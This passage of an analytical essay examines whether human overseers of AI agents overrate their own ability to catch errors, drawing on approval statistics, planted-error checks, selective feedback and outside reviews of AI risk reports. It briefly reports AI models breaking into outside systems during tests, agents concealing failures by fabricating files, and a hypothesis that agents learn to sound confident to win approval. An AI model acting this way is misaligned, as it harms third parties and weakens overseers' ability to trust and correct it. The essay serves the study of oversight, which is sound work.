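The tasks and participants differ too much to rank the studies fairly, but the lowest rate comes from the only study in which harmful items were rare. Players in the game knew that threats were coming and saw one every few seconds, while Anthropic's testers knew only that the company was evaluating them in some way. Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary work, so an overseer who assumed they would catch as many at work as in the game could badly overestimate themselves. If they caught 66% in the game and 14% at work, their judged-to-actual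 ratio would be about 4.7.

Errors were frequent in all the studies that had people rate their confidence, so nobody knows how confident overseers are when errors are rare. If their confidence stays the same while their detection rate falls, they may overestimate themselves by more than any of these studies suggests. But their confidence could also fall as they grow bored and notice that they are clicking without reading.

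Few people notice when an agent sets out to deceive them, and those who sense a risk often don't act on it.

### What developers' records show

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) says that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Developers have published some records of real use, which cover far more people but contain less information about each decision.

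Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Numbers like these look like evidence of careless overseers, but an approval rate is not a detection rate. Suppose that one request in every 100 is harmful:

Two overseers review the same 100 requests, one of which is harmful, and each approves 97% of them. Overseer A refuses the harmful request and two harmless ones, for a detection rate of 100%. Overseer B approves the harmful request and refuses three harmless ones, for a detection rate of 0%.

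The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they are willing to say no, at least when they have an opinion about how to do the job. They may reject plans more often than commands because they read plans more carefully, as Anthropic suggests, or because plans contain more to disagree with.

Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Other developers also let software make most of these decisions. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes an automated reviewer in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. With the reviewer on, users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

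Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% by the time they have completed 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

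Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support that interpretation. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

But interruptions reveal only the problems users noticed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, on which it makes more mistakes. Someone who used to catch five errors out of ten might now catch nine out of thirty. They would interrupt almost twice as often, even though their detection rate had fallen from 50% to 30%. They might well feel they had become better at the job.

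Neither these records nor the browser game results include people's estimates of their own performance, so they can't show overconfidence. A user who switches off the permission checks may believe that they would still spot anything serious, or may know that they aren't checking, like the interviewee who called it a discipline problem.

Asking the testers one more question in Anthropic's experiment would have helped to tell these apart: "If ten dangerous commands had come up during your session, how many would you have refused?" An average answer above 1.4 would have pointed to overestimation. Anthropic would have had to ask after the session but before revealing the planted command, because asking at the start would have told the testers what to look for.

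## Are overseers too confident in themselves or in the agent?

An overseer who lets too many errors through may believe that they would have caught them, or that there were hardly any to catch. A simple formula shows how either belief leads to the same result:

expected missed errors = actions × agent's error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 2% of them wrong, and the overseer catches 60% of the errors. The agent makes 20 errors and 8 get past the overseer. An overseer could expect only 2 to get past for either of these reasons:

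| | Agent's error rate | Detection rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What really happens | 2% | 60% | 8 |
| Overseer overrates their own checking | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| Overseer overrates the agent | 0.5% | 60% | 2 |

Overseers who overestimate their own checking and overseers who overestimate the agent have the same reason to relax, but only the first group resembles remote operators who overestimate their own control.

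An overseer who makes a fairly small mistake about their own checking can greatly underestimate how many errors they miss. An overseer who thinks they catch 90% of an agent's errors but actually catches 60% overestimates their detection rate by a factor of 1.5. They expect to miss 10% of the errors but miss 40%, which is four times as many. If they judged their detection rate correctly, they would have to underestimate the agent's error rate by a factor of four to be equally wrong about missed errors.

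Most studies ask people how sure they are of a result, but that can't distinguish the two overseers. After each overseer removes the 12 errors they caught, 8 of the remaining 988 actions are wrong, so 99.2% are right. Both overseers would estimate about 99.8%.

Either mistake can also lead to the other. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors and an overseer catches 12. If the overseer believes they caught 90%, they will conclude that the agent made only about 13, and so overrate it. Trust in the agent can also lead overseers to overrate their own checking. One AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described examining a system's work at first and then deciding, "Okay, I can offload this." Someone like this would be overrating their checking if they checked less carefully but still believed they would notice a problem.

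### Deferring to a machine

Researchers can separate trust in a machine from skill at finding errors by making the errors obvious. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. The mark was too harsh when four were right (the fair mark was 8) and too generous when only one was right (the fair mark was 2). The teachers then gave their own mark.

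| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original mark too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Original mark too generous | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. For generous marks, the difference was not statistically significant.

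The AI label can't explain most of the uncorrected error. A teacher who left a harsh mark at 5 would be 3 points from the fair mark, so an average distance of 1.4 points means that nearly half of the error remained even when the mark was attributed to a colleague. The AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points.

It is also unclear why the label had any effect. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The teachers' ratings only partly support this. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, which would require teachers to have thought the AI more able than a colleague. But the study also reports that teachers rated the AI less able than a colleague, for both harsh and generous marks. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have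 been justifying their choice.

On average, the teachers neither agreed nor disagreed that AI can grade fairly, and they were slightly unwilling to let it try. Some may have left the AI's mark unchanged because they held the AI responsible for it, which Goulas and colleagues found to be another likely influence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people defer to AI than that they overestimate its accuracy. But the teachers' overconfidence in their own ability to find errors can't explain the result, because the errors were already in plain view.

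### Estimating how often a machine is right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The choice of questions may have made people look more trusting than they are. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. The objection to overconfidence tests full of tricky questions also applies here.

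The results on explanations don't depend on that choice, because they compare explanations with one another. Some participants saw long explanations, short ones and bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident that the model was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, where guessing would give 0.5.

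An agent's action trace also consists largely of explanation, so a longer trace could make an overseer trust the agent more without helping them find its errors. The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested similarly raised confidence without helping people catch more errors. But the models in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues are now old, and participants judged single answers without looking anything up. An overseer who can open the agent's sources has more evidence for judging its work.

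The wording "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in a model's answers, and "I am sure" raised it. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At least some of the overtrust therefore seems to come from how confident the model's wording sounds, which has little to do with how people rate their own abilities.

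But people sometimes trust machines too little. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions and their own information as independent, though two readings of the same patient's case will often share mistakes. On average, the AI predictions did not improve their performance. Radiologists have their own trained opinion to weigh against the AI's, whereas most of the people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had no expertise in the questions.

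### Overrating one's own results

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked the same people about themselves and about the machine. In their first study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT beside them, and had to consult it at least once per question. Afterwards, they guessed how many they had got right, how many ChatGPT would have got right alone, and how many they would have got right without it:

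| | Average guess | Actual score | Guess ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 | 1.27 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 | 1.30 |
| Person without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 | 1.23 |

The last actual score comes from 3,543 other people who took the same test without AI, so that ratio is only a rough guide. The guesses about ChatGPT's score also varied more than answers between 0 and 20 could, so a few people must have entered numbers outside that range. This probably had little effect on the average, because the 59 people who scored exactly 14 also guessed 17.7 on average, and their guesses varied much less.

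People's opinion of ChatGPT could account for all of the top row's overestimate of how well they did when working with it. On average, they placed themselves 1.2 points below ChatGPT when they were actually 0.7 points below, so they did not overrate what they themselves added. If they had known ChatGPT's true score and still placed themselves 1.2 points below it, they would have guessed about 12.4 for themselves, slightly less than they actually scored.

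Carelessness is unlikely to explain the overestimates. In a second study, with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues offered money for accurate self-assessment and found the same pattern. About half of the participants worked without AI, according to Aalto University, where several of the researchers work.

Knowing about AI didn't prevent overconfidence either. In the first study, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overrated their scores slightly more (the correlation was .21). This is consistent with the Greek experiment, where the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were confident with technology but no significant effect on less confident teachers.

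People who use AI can also underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. People without AI exceeded their predictions by 0.93 points, and people who had AI but no other intervention exceeded theirs by 0.53 points. The difference between these groups was not statistically significant. As with the baseball fans, the direction of the error seems to depend on the task.

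### When overconfidence leads to more intervention

Someone who overrates their own ability may also interfere too much. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, had 249 people answer logic questions alone, then see an AI's advice and decide whether to change their answer. The AI was right on four questions out of every six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had finally got right:

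| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% |

In a study by He and colleagues, people who overrated themselves followed the AI less often and did worse. They conclude that overestimating one's performance leads people to rely too little on AI. Lee and Moray's plant operators similarly preferred manual control when they were more confident in themselves than in the machine.

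But the causation could partly run the other way, with ignoring the AI leading people to be counted as overconfident. The AI was right two thirds of the time, which was better than most participants, so people who ignored it tended to score low. A low score makes any given estimate more likely to be too high. Suppose two people both guess that they got four questions right, but the one who followed the AI got four and the one who ignored it got two. Only the second counts as overrating themselves, although both made the same guess.

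Even if the conclusion is right, it is about confidence in doing a task, not in checking it. A programmer who thinks they could write better code than the agent may read every line and change half of it, while one who thinks they would spot any bug at a glance may hardly read the code. Both are overconfident in themselves, but only the second is likely to supervise too loosely. A study that measures how good overseers think they are at the underlying job could therefore find that the most overconfident intervene the most.

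### Mistaken beliefs about saved time

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own work with AI concerns speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in early 2025 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

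The developers predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut that time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

A high opinion of the tools explains the developers' forecasts better than a high opinion of their own skill. Economists and machine-learning experts, who weren't predicting their own performance, were even more optimistic than the developers, expecting AI to cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively. Confidence in the tools doesn't explain why, after doing the work, the developers still believed AI had saved them time. They never did the same task with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the two directly and correct that belief.

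The slowdown may have since disappeared. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates have margins of error wide enough to include no change. They probably understate the benefit, because many developers refused to do some of their work without AI and so didn't take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

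Developers who now say AI saves them time may therefore be right, but they could still be wrong about how much. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median answer among 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. METR looked more closely at seven people who reported especially large gains in the value of their work. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both were overstating their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

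The trial is mainly useful as evidence that people can work with an AI for weeks and keep a mistaken belief about what it does for them. It doesn't measure supervision directly, since a developer can be wrong about how long a task took and still catch every bug in it.

### Which mistake has more support?

The evidence that people overrate the machine is stronger. Participants in the studies by Steyvers and Fernandes overestimated its accuracy when asked directly. Many of the drivers who hit an obstacle in the test-track experiments had expected the car to avoid it. Teachers deferred to an AI's harsh mark even though they needed no special skill to see that it was wrong. The radiologists are an important exception, which suggests that people trust a machine less when they can form their own expert opinion.

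Most of the evidence that overseers overrate their own checking comes from comments by a few people, such as the participants in the trial-display study who believed they had been thorough when they had missed information. This belief might be common, but researchers have rarely asked about it separately from trust in the agent.

Some of the shortcuts people take could reflect either mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes unit tests (automatic checks on small parts of a program). Relying on the plan means trusting the agent, but relying on the tests could mean either trusting the agent to have written good code or overrating how well the tests find bad code.

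On current evidence, lax supervision of AI looks more like misplaced trust in a machine than like an operator's overestimate of their own reach. This weakens the case for carry-over. The case would be weaker still if researchers had measured overseers' confidence in both the agent and themselves, and found that they judged their own checking accurately.

### Measuring the two beliefs separately

A researcher could separate the beliefs with two questions. Suppose 100 overseers each review 50 of an agent's actions, and the agent gets 2% of its actions wrong. After the review, but before anyone learns the results, the researcher asks:

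- "Out of 1,000 actions like these, how many would the agent get wrong?"
- "Suppose that ten of the actions you reviewed had been wrong. How many of those ten would you have caught?"

The second question, like the one suggested for Anthropic's testers, fixes the number of errors, so a high opinion of the agent shouldn't affect the answer. The researcher can then calculate how much each belief contributes:

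actual misses ÷ expected misses = (actual error rate ÷ believed error rate) × (actual share missed ÷ believed share missed)

If the overseers really catch 60% of errors but on average answer "10 in 1,000" and "eight out of ten", the calculation is:

8 ÷ 2 = (2% ÷ 1%) × (40% ÷ 20%) = 2 × 2

In this case, the two mistakes contribute equally. If the result were 4 × 1, the overseers would have overrated only the agent. If it were 1 × 4, they would have overrated only their own checking.

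The calculation works better for groups than for individuals. Each overseer would see only about one error, which is too few to measure their detection rate. Together they would see about 100, enough to estimate the group's rate to within about 10 percentage points. Averaging the answers also avoids dividing by zero when someone claims they would have caught all ten.

In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants who said they had noticed errors in an AI's recommendations estimated what share had been wrong. The average estimate was 24.4% among those who had been warned about possible errors and 20.5% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages leave out participants who noticed no errors, who may well have trusted the AI most.

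A further test would be to tell half the overseers the agent's true error rate before they start. If overseers are lax because they overrate the agent, the informed half should check more carefully and catch more errors than the others. If the informed half still missed far more errors than they expected to, they would be overrating their own checking.

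## Can overseers learn their limits from experience, as operators do?

In the Vive Pro headset experiment, eight real reaches cut the average overestimate from 22% to 3%. Overseers may learn more slowly because they may get less feedback. Someone who reaches for an object sees at once where their hand ends up and whether it touched the target, but an overseer who approves an agent's work may never find out whether approving it was right. If overseers did learn as quickly, a few weeks of work would correct their mistaken beliefs about their own checking, and those beliefs would hardly matter.

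### Which feedback corrects a reach?

*Reaching Between Worlds* (Gagnon, Finney and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of feedback. In the first experiment, 60 people sat at a table with their shirts clipped to the chair to keep them from leaning forward. An experimenter measured each person's reach while their eyes were closed, so they learned little from the measurement. Participants then said whether they could touch a cube at each of 21 distances, first on the real table and then on a virtual copy of it in a headset.

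Everyone then did six practice trials in the headset, answering by moving a hand sideways into a virtual "yes" or "no" box. One group did only that, so they saw their hand move but didn't learn whether they were right. A second group also heard "correct" or "incorrect". A third group heard the same feedback and then reached for the cube. Afterwards, everyone repeated the full set of judgments in the headset and at the real table.

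A second experiment, with another 60 people, used augmented reality. The headset showed live video of the real room with a virtual cube added. The judged-to-actual ratios below are averages over all three groups:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, virtual table | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| First experiment, real table | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Second experiment, augmented reality | 1.25 | 1.14 |
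| Second experiment, real table | 1.29 | 1.12 |

In virtual reality, the three groups improved by about the same amount, so moving a hand sideways seemed to help as much as reaching for the cube. In augmented reality, when people set the cube to the limit of their reach, the movement group's estimates didn't change from one round of practice to the next. Gagnon and colleagues suggest this is because people in augmented reality could see their own hands all along, while those in virtual reality first saw a hand during practice.

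The researchers tested whether the learning carried over to the real table by checking whether the people who changed most in the headset also changed most outside it. In virtual reality, they found a significant correlation only in the group that reached for the cube (.55). In augmented reality, the correlations were .62 for that group, .51 for those who were only told whether they were right, and .42 for the movement group, though this last correlation fell just short of significance. They conclude that improvement carries over to the real world only with outcome feedback.

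The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. With 20 people in each group, correlations of .42 and .62 could easily differ by chance. Judgments at the real table also improved on average across all three groups, and the analysis found no sign that the size of the improvement depended on the feedback. Practice alone might explain some of the improvement, since each participant had made about 200 judgments before the final test. A group that repeated the judgments without practice trials would have helped settle this.

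Even the improvement in virtual reality depends on the measure. When people moved the cube themselves, they initially set their limit too cautiously, at 0.93 times their real reach. After the first round of practice, they set it about 0.05 lower, so by this measure practice made them less accurate.

In the first experiment, the same people overestimated their reach less at the virtual table than at the real one, so a headset doesn't always make the error worse. However, they always saw the real table first and may have become more careful by the time they put on the headset.

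### Learning the wrong lesson

People can also learn their limits well in training and then misjudge them when conditions change. Gagnon and colleagues describe an experiment by Day and others in which people practised in virtual reality with an artificially long arm. Afterwards, they gave higher estimates of their real-world reach than people who had practised with an arm of normal length.

In two other experiments they describe, people judged whether they could pass through gaps in augmented reality. Those who heard "correct" or "incorrect" after judging brought their estimates closer to their shoulder width. Those who walked through and heard whether they had hit the sides decided they needed wider gaps, although their first estimates had already exceeded their shoulder width. Both groups may have learned something true. People sway as they walk, just as a robot's operator drifts, so they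 need more room than the width of their shoulders.

Learning about one task may help little with another. Gagnon, Stefanucci and colleagues (2023) found that people who practised carrying a pole through virtual doorways also judged doorways better in augmented reality, but only the display had changed, not the task. *Calibration of perception fails to transfer between functionally similar affordances* compared two tasks, and found that learning did not transfer between squeezing sideways through a doorway without getting stuck and another way of fitting through sideways. Similarly, an overseer who has learned how often they catch wrong prices may have little idea how often they catch leaked passwords.

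### What operators and overseers find out

Schmidlin and Jones (2016), in *Do Tele-Operators Learn to Better Judge Whether a Robot Can Pass Through an Aperture?*, tracked operators' judgments over seven blocks of trials. The operators improved only on openings that the robot could not pass, which are the ones where an overestimate does harm. Like the people in the headset who never rejected a ball within reach, they may have started with little room to improve on the passable openings.

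At work, operators are especially likely to discover this kind of mistake. An operator who drives at a gap that is too narrow soon hits the side. One who rejects a gap that was wide enough goes another way and never finds out. Overseers tend to have the opposite experience:

| | Operator | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly says yes | The robot gets stuck, and the operator sees it | The error stays in the work, perhaps unnoticed |
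| Wrongly says no | The robot never tries the gap | The overseer looks for the fault and finds none |

Operators therefore often find out when they have been too optimistic, while overseers mostly find out when they have been too suspicious. Given the same amount of experience, we would expect operators to overestimate their control less over time and overseers to keep overestimating theirs, even if both started with the same error and were equally willing to learn.

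This is only a tendency. A programmer who approves faulty code may see it crash that afternoon, while someone who approves a slightly wrong savings estimate for aquarium passes may never have a reason to check it again.

### Why an overseer's record misleads

Psychologists call this selective feedback, meaning that people see the results of some decisions but not others. For example, an employer sees how the people they hired turned out, but not how the people they rejected would have done. *Confidence in Judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) uses selective feedback to explain why people stay confident in judgments that are not very good.

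Suppose 80 of 100 applicants could do a job and the employer hires 20 by drawing lots. About 16 of the 20 will do well. The employer may conclude that they are a good judge of people, although they used no judgment and turned away about 64 capable applicants. If the employer also trains the new staff well, more of them will succeed, and the employer will seem an even better judge.

An overseer's approvals can look just as reassuring. The overseer from the earlier example, who catches 12 of an agent's 20 errors in 1,000 actions, approves 988 actions, and 99.2% of those are right. An overseer who approves everything without looking is right 98% of the time. Neither record gives much reason to worry, and the difference is too small to notice from day to day.

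Counting the errors doesn't help if the missed ones stay hidden. The overseer in this example really catches 12 of 20, or 60%, but can count only the errors they know about:

| Missed errors that come to light | Errors the overseer knows about | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| 1 of 8 | 13 | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| 4 of 8 | 16 | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| All 8 | 20 | 12 of 20 (60%) |

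The general formula is:

apparent detection rate = d ÷ (d + s × (1 − d))

Here d is the true detection rate and s is the share of missed errors that later come to light. If s is one in eight, an overseer who catches 60% of errors will seem to catch 92%, so taking the record at face value gives a judged-to-actual ratio of about 1.5. The ratio rises as d falls, reaching 3.3 for an overseer who catches only 20% but seems to catch 67%.

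More experience doesn't correct this. After ten such periods, the overseer will have caught 120 of 130 known errors, which is still 92%, and will have more reason to feel sure of that figure. They could correct it if they knew what share of misses are discovered, but they can't learn that from the same record.

Something similar can happen to a whole company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is about tests in which its Claude models were supposed to attack simulated computer systems. A configuration mistake gave the models access to the real internet, and in some cases they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests, found three incidents and disclosed them in July.

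The search had left out a set of records that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August and found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. In July, the company would have counted all three known incidents as found, but the discovery changed that count to three out of four.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search with a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Finding known incidents also doesn't show whether the search would find kinds of incident that nobody has recognised yet.

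These searches were largely automated, so they are better evidence of hidden misses than of how people judge themselves. A personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), notes that Anthropic also found an eleven-month gap in one of its automated classifiers and revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to find out how many errors an overseer misses is to plant some and count how many they catch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they call the planted errors "canaries". They suggest that an employer could respond to missed canaries by giving the overseer a break, a different task or retraining. Similarly, airport security software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

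Mitchell and colleagues did not test the idea, but Anthropic's experiment shows that planting an error can reveal a problem. Each paid tester's session included one planted dangerous command, and few testers refused it. Without that command, a tester who approved every request would have looked the same as one who read every request and found nothing wrong.

Testing a thousand people with one planted command each gives a good estimate for the group but almost no information about any one person. If an overseer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50–69%. Someone who reviews 50 actions a day from an agent that gets 2% wrong will encounter about one real error a day. Adding one planted error a day would produce the rougher estimate in 20 working days and the better one in 100.

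Planting these errors would also double the number the overseer encounters. If people are more alert when errors are common, they might catch a larger share while the planting goes on than after it stops. That might suit an employer who plans to plant errors permanently, but one who stops after a month of testing would probably overestimate the share people catch during the rest of the year.

The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. If an overseer catches 90% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, telling them "90%" would give them a measured score that overstates how well they catch real errors. Similarly, the people who trained with a long virtual arm went on to trust it in the real world. Errors that an agent hides would be especially hard to imitate. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on agents that concealed their failures, for example by fabricating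 files.

An employer would also have to count false alarms, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The planted errors would need to be harmless if missed, so a planted command must not actually delete anything.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge staff rather than help them, and people who know that will try to do well on the test. They might learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

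Some signs are easier to monitor, such as whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These can suggest that someone has stopped paying attention, but they don't measure the detection rate, since a quick reviewer may have become good at the job.

Rechecking a random sample of approvals would find real errors, so nobody would need to invent realistic ones. But it takes a lot of work when errors are rare. Of the 988 actions approved in the earlier example, 8 were wrong. A second reviewer who rechecked 100 of them at random without making a mistake would still have about a 42% chance of finding none of the 8.

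### Telling overseers how they did

Once an employer knows an overseer's detection rate, it can tell the overseer. The evidence that this would correct the overseer's self-assessment comes mainly from studies of reaching. In augmented reality, people's estimates of their reach gradually improved when they were told "correct" or "incorrect", though they improved faster when people reached for a cube. In virtual reality, this verbal feedback had no detectable advantage over moving a hand sideways.

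An overseer's closest equivalent to attempting the reach might be seeing each missed error soon after approving it, along with where it was visible in the action trace. This would tell them more than a monthly percentage. It would also show them which kinds of error they miss, which would help where one skill doesn't carry over to another. In the browser game, for example, an overall figure would have made players seem better than they were at noticing attempts to read things outside the task.

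Some people may learn little from any of this, like the students in West and Stanovich's study who stayed overconfident after seeing their mistakes.

Telling someone their detection rate can also correct their opinion of themselves without making them better at the job. An overseer who catches 60% of errors but believes they catch 90% can bring their judged-to-actual ratio down to 1 either by lowering their estimate to 60% or by learning to catch 90%. A person's reach stays much the same during an experiment, so feedback on reaching mostly changes their belief about it. Feedback on checking might change both the belief and the detection rate, so a study would have to measure both to know which had changed.

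Correcting overseers' beliefs about how many errors they catch would be useful even if they didn't catch any more. Someone who knows they miss four errors in ten can ask for a second reviewer, or keep the agent away from work where a missed error would have serious consequences.

### Asking an outsider

Outside reviewers don't depend on the overseer's own record, and they have less reason to think well of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The three reviewers work for METR, which ran the developer speed trial.

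Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

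The reviewers mostly accepted Anthropic's view of how dangerous its models were but doubted its ability to notice if that changed. An overseer can be wrong about either, and a company's own record may not help it tell the two apart, because few known incidents could mean that the models are harmless or that the monitoring is poor.

But the review did not measure how much the monitoring missed. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They gave reasons to be less sure, but nobody knows the true level of risk, so we can't tell whether their assessment was more accurate than Anthropic's.

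Reviewers with better access may still be unable to show the public what they saw. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. The first results came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but said the models might already have crossed a threshold the company had set as an early warning.

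A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but other people can't check how it reached them, so they have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

Reviewers also have no agreed standard to apply. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove false, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A reviewer of AI monitoring has no equivalent of the books that an accountant checks against the cash in a safe.

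While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found the records its first search had left out. This is the clearest case of outside review exposing a missed error. Preparing for the reviewer made the company look again, before the reviewer had found anything. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that some of the benefit of review comes before the reviewer starts.

### When experience makes overseers worse

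The discussion so far has treated an overseer's real ability as fixed and only their opinion of it as changing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who use AI for long periods lose the skills they need to oversee it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails.

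If overseers get worse at catching errors when they stop practising, a past measurement can become an overestimate even if they grow no more confident. Suppose someone was told they caught 60% of errors last year and still expects to. If they now catch 50%, their estimate is 1.2 times their actual rate. An operator's reach doesn't shrink with disuse, so an operator who has learned it can rely on that knowledge for longer.

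The evidence for this decline is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of people losing skills after using AI, developers' accounts of feeling distant from the code they review, and early results suggesting reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this evidence comes from tracking overseers' detection rates over months. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but the drop was far too fast to be explained by lost expertise. Boredom or habit seems more likely.

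The argument's claim that skill at the underlying job matters has better support. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did. If programmers who stop writing code decline towards the beginners' level, they will miss more defects. This comparison doesn't show whether they decline that far, or at all.

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not adapt to agents as they learned when to trust search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The second is that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This rapid change is a problem for feedback too, because a detection rate measured on one version of an agent may not hold for the next. A better agent may make fewer mistakes,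 but those mistakes may be harder to spot in more plausible work.

They also describe how poor checking could make agents harder to check. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of the agents. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, the agents could learn to sound confident. This is a hypothesis, but if correct, it would weaken the case that experience alone will improve oversight, because the agent would be learning from the same misleading record as the overseer.

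Their suggested remedies include having people regularly do the work without AI, rotating them between tasks, and training them to notice when their attention is slipping. The training relies on an ability that may itself be failing. Planted errors, audits and scheduled breaks work even if the overseer feels fine. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so employers may have to require them.

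### What the EU AI Act requires

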